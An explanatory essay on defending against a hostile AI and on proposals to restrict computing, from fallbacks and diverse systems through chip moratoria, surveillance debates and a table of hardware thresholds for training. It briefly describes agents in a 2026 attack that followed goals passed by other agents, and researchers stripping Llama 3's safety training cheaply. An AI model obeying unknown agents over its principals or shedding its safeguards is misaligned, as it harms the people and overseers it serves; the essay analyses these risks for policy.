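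Manual fallbacks let people disconnect for a while without disaster. During the FAA's failure some radio and radar channels kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Paper records worked less well in British hospitals, where staff had to cancel operations. Fallbacks cost money and need regular practice, and organisations tend to drop them when the computers are reliable. But a hospital that can run on paper for a week gives its technicians a week to erase and rebuild its computers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of RAND favour resilience over trying to slow AI down, and want the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

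Using a variety of operating systems also helps. The CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers, but Macs and Linux machines running the company's software kept working. If hospitals, banks and governments used several kinds of system, an intruder would need a different way into each. But small organisations would find a mixture harder to maintain, and every kind of system has its own flaws.

If many companies ran capable AI systems to protect their customers' computers, a hostile AI would have to defeat all of them, and the defenders would have far more computing power. This defense would fail if the defending systems joined the attacker. Agents running different OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. Defending systems would therefore have to come from different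 developers and resist instructions from unknown sources.

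## Proposals to restrict computing itself

Separate networks and paper fallbacks would let people keep their computers, but some writers have concluded that people can be safe from machines only if they limit the machines. This idea is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country where a scholar has persuaded people that machines would evolve to supplant them. They have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they chose after a long argument over whether to keep a mangle, a press for laundry. The dispute led to a civil war that is said to have halved the population. Officials confiscate the traveller's watch. Butler wrote satire, but anyone who wants to restrict computers also has to decide which ones to restrict and how to enforce the limit.

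### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) about genetic engineering, robots and molecular machines that could copy themselves out of control. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

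Joy acknowledged that enforcement would be harder than it had been for nuclear weapons, which were fairly easy to separate from civilian work and whose tests released radioactivity that inspectors could measure. The new technologies were commercial from the start, so inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as buildings, "on an unprecedented scale", and people would lose some privacy. He also recognized that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely.

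Joy's main example of success was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the 1972 convention. The example was a poor one, because the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons program, Biopreparat, for nearly two decades despite that convention.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the dangers as seriously as Joy did but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that nanotechnology comes from many separate projects to make things smaller, so nobody could stop it as a single field. He also argued that a broad ban would push the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. The futurist Jamais Cascio made a similar argument in *Open the Future* (2004), an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, but he expected "secretive government agencies" and large corporations to be among those who continued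 the work.

Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning narrow bans on the most dangerous designs. In one design he favoured, self-replicating machines would have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. The proposed AI chips that stop computing without a fresh permit would work in much the same way. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the advance of these technologies. But his alternative included computer-assisted police surveillance, so he and Joy disagreed more about how much to ban than about whether the authorities would have to watch people.

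### From knowledge to processors

Joy wanted to limit research, but Anthony Berglas, an Australian computer scientist, proposed limiting the production of ever more powerful processors in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, a paper he circulated from the late 2000s. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, identified chip factories as the industry's weak point. Each generation of chips needs a more expensive factory, so fewer companies can afford one, and such large buildings are hard to hide or replace. Regulation or an attack could therefore slow the whole industry.

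Gwern targeted computing in general. Since then AI chips have become separate products, and most recent plans try to spare phones and laptops. Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, proposes halting the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in one respect, suggesting in their book that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That is half the limit in the treaty that their MIRI colleagues drafted. They chose a low number because they don't claim to know that eight is safe.

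### Why critics expect a police state

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, one critic argued that a halt might never end. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research quickly, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. The critic expected AI to follow the German pattern, because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. Governments might also fear that lifting the pause would cause a sudden jump in capability, as companies began to use the hardware and methods they had accumulated.

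The critic then argued that maintaining a halt for decades would probably require something like a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join, because a country that broke the halt might become enormously rich. Governments have a strong common interest in closing tax havens, but the havens survive because each one gains from being a haven. The reward for building AI could be far larger.

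A government that restricted computing would have more to watch each year, because the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made computation ten times as expensive, a little over three halvings, or seven to ten years at that rate, would cancel the effect.

The critic thought that training might eventually become very cheap, because the human brain already shows that intelligence can run on about 12 watts. By one common estimate the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain does roughly

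10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

while growing up and learning a profession. That equals the ceiling on training in MIRI's treaty, and in 2023 it cost about $1 million. The comparison proves less than it seems to, since nobody knows how to train a network as efficiently as a child learns, and evolution did some of the work before the child was born. But it does suggest that physics won't keep dangerous training expensive.

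Better methods would be even harder to stop, because researchers find many of them in small experiments and publish them. Stopping them would require policing what most people regard as free speech. The critic concluded that a halt of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, but admitted that this was uncertain. The damage might also outlast the halt, much as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

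A second critic in the same debate called the enforcing power an existential danger, because an authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere might become a permanent tyranny. The critic also expected governments to enforce the ban badly. Researchers would work remotely for laboratories in countries that had not joined, and tension between the two groups of countries might lead to war. If governments stopped AI training but let chips improve, each dollar would buy about 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

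*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had already described what such enforcement might look like. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Ordinary policing would not be enough, because a single person could destroy a city. One possible answer was for everyone to wear a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. If the software detected suspicious activity, it would alert an official, who could send the police.

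Bostrom calculated that if monitoring cost about $140 a year per person, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. The total for 8 billion people would be about $1.1 trillion, well under half of what the world spends on its armed forces, so money would not be a serious obstacle. Bostrom wrote that a sufficiently dangerous invention might require such a scheme, and he recognised that a government could abuse it.

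### What defenders of a halt answer

Defenders reply that the world already controls the production of nuclear weapons without totalitarian rule. Inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants, not private homes. Advanced chip factories are rarer than nuclear sites, and PCs have long been fast enough for most everyday purposes, so governments could stop the race for faster hardware without inconveniencing most people. One defender proposed AI chips that need regular unlocking codes, with the keys divided among several holders so that no thief or government could run the chips alone.

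This answer works as long as a dangerous project needs a lot of rare equipment. The critics expect that to change, which would make the answer much weaker.

Another reply is that most people would rather give up the halt than wear cameras around their necks. If so, a global tyranny is less likely, but the halt would probably fail. The first critic pointed out that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so a government that monitors everyone is conceivable.

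Some advocates argue that acting early would require less surveillance. If governments dismantled the most advanced chip factories now, they would need to monitor only the few people who know how to rebuild them, not the public. If they waited until dangerous AI was cheap to build, they would be much more tempted to spy on everyone. This argument is sound if chips remain essential, but it requires assuming that the danger is real before most governments are convinced of it.

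Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, answered parts of the objection in a 2026 essay written in a personal capacity. He doubts that every country has the incentives of a tax haven. Suppose a government thinks that the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is racing, the government has good reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so holding back is probably better. Each government would then comply as long as it expected the other to, which makes a world government less necessary. Carlsmith acknowledges that leaders who did not believe in the danger would race regardless.

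He is less confident about how long a pause could last. He thinks a large coalition could control chips well enough to keep anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. But better methods may make a pause of several decades unworkable, because governments would need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary" to be confident that nobody was doing secret research. He thinks a government could discourage such research at home fairly well, as it does with some dangerous biology, but that one state would find it difficult to check on another.

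Carlsmith's main worry about a halt is that it could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can stop an AI project without running its own, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. No neutral regulator exists between countries, so the enforcer might be a single international AI project or the strongest army. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring openness and giving the rules an expiry date, which MIRI's treaty lacks. He adds that unrestrained AI development could also give one company or government too much power.

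Carlsmith also considers what people would lose by waiting. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe superintelligence could prevent those deaths, he estimates that each year of delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks researchers could probably achieve this for some years, but perhaps not for decades. According to his essay, Bostrom has calculated that people alive today would benefit from a delay of a few years at most. Both calculations assume that superintelligence would greatly lengthen life, and delay would do much less harm if it didn't.

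### A ladder of restriction

How much a halt would reduce ordinary computing depends on how small a machine could do dangerous work. For each kind of hardware, the table estimates how much better methods would have to reduce the computation needed to train a model as capable as Grok 4 before that hardware could do it in a year. The last column assumes that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year.

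| Hardware | How many exist | Necessary fall in computation | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H100s in a data centre | About 20 million leading AI chips in all | None | 0 |
| A cluster of 100 H100s | Number of clusters unknown | 400-fold | 5 |
| One PC with a gaming card | Probably a few hundred million cards | 200,000-fold | 11 |
| One laptop without such a card | Over a billion PCs of all kinds, and over 4 billion smartphones | 4 million-fold | 14 |
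| 10,000 gaming PCs linked over the internet | About 6 billion people online | 20-fold | 3 |

These rough estimates count a gaming PC as a fifth of an H100 and a laptop as a hundredth. They ignore memory limits, which would stop most single machines from holding a large model. They also ignore the computation wasted by training over the internet, which would add a year or two to the last row. If a dangerous model needed ten times as much computation as Grok 4, each wait would be about two years longer. Faster progress would shorten the waits, by about half if the computation needed fell tenfold each year.

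### AI chips in data centres

At first, governments would have to restrict only the chips in large data centres. Harpaz accepts that stopping production would disrupt scientific computing, weather models, medical imaging and finance, and puts the cost in the trillions of dollars. He expects a severe fall in share prices and probably a recession, citing estimates that AI investment provided 20% to 40% of American economic growth in 2025. He argues that delay would make this worse, because the economy depends more on AI spending each year.

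Existing chips would keep working under his plan, and as they wore out, chips that can run models but not train them could replace some of them. People would keep existing AI services but lose the growth in them. Even removing every AI chip would leave society computerised. In the mid-2010s, before data centres held large numbers of these chips, people already had smartphones, online banking and streaming video. So at this level of restriction, the claim that suppressing AI means a less computerised society is mostly false, although investors, cloud companies and scientists would lose a great deal.

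### Small clusters

Universities, hospitals, film studios and small firms own most of the small clusters. Under a limit like MIRI's, they could still use as much computing as before, but registering or moving their chips would be inconvenient and would reduce their control over their data. At the recent rate of progress, such a limit would become necessary within about five years, so a government planning a decades-long halt would have to include it from the start, as MIRI does.

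Even under the cap of eight chips that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, a server with eight H100s could run a model with a trillion parameters. Harpaz reports that researchers needed only one chip and less than an hour to remove the safety training from Llama 3 70B, an open model, at a cost of less than $2.50. A limit on small clusters would therefore slow the training of new models but do little to prevent the misuse of those already published.

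### Gaming cards

In 2012, two gaming graphics cards were enough to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current boom in neural networks. Gamers, animators, architects, engineers and hobbyists now own cards of this kind. Governments might begin by limiting how many each buyer could own, because 500 of them would equal a cluster of 100 H100s. They would need to restrict single cards only after about eleven years of progress at the recent rate.

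Under a ban, people might use as much computing as before but own much less of it. Video games could continue, for example, because companies already run them in data centres and stream them to players. But players with poor connections would lose out, as would amateurs who write their own AI programs or prefer to keep their work at home.

Enforcement would become far more intrusive at this point. Inspectors can check a few thousand data centres without entering anyone's home, but they can't do that with hundreds of millions of cards. If there were 300 million cards and owners handed over 99% of them, the remaining 3 million would be equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. These cards would be scattered, and most of their owners would have no interest in training AI. But if a halt depended on finding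 them, it would require the cooperation or surveillance of ordinary households, and the critics' argument is strongest against that requirement.

### All fast processors

Governments could freeze processors at their present speed or take fast ones away. A freeze would be fairly mild for most users, who could go on replacing their phones and laptops with equally good ones. They would miss out on longer battery life and whatever new uses faster chips would have made possible. But a freeze would do nothing about the billions of devices that people already own.

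Recalling fast personal computers would be drastic. If nobody could own a machine faster than a 2005 desktop PC, which did perhaps 10¹⁰ operations a second, people would still have email, spreadsheets and the web, but not modern smartphones, good video calls or many of the programs that businesses now depend on. Such a PC is about a thousand times slower than the laptop in the table. If better methods cut the computation needed for training by two-thirds every year, the recall would delay home training by only about six years.

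The claim is therefore true at this level of restriction, but the sacrifice would still not suppress AI for decades unless research also slowed greatly. If governments could slow research that much, they would probably never need to confiscate laptops, because home training would remain far off. Even if the computation needed fell by a third each year, the rate Rahman assumes for a world under the treaty, it would take almost 40 years for training on a laptop to become possible.

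### Networks

Networks are out of order on the ladder, because 10,000 gaming PCs working together could reach the benchmark long before a single PC could. Governments could prevent that without disconnecting everyone. The police could find any project that recruited thousands of volunteers and block its software, but a private project that bought its own machines would be much harder to find.

A cap on upload speeds might help a little. The evader Rahman describes needs nearly 40 megabits a second for each cluster, while a video call needs only a few. A limit of 5 megabits a second would slow large backups and hamper people who send big files for work, but most people could tolerate it. Developers would probably respond by compressing their data further, as Covenant-72B's developers did. To be sure of stopping a hidden project, the authorities would have to read people's traffic or cut their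 connections.

A hostile AI system that could run on ordinary PCs would present a similar choice. Separating networks for the long term would cost far more than the temporary shutdown RAND considered. Hospitals, banks and factories could keep their computers but would lose much of the benefit of connecting them. Such a separation would be necessary only if dangerous models became small enough to run on home computers and no defence could keep them out.
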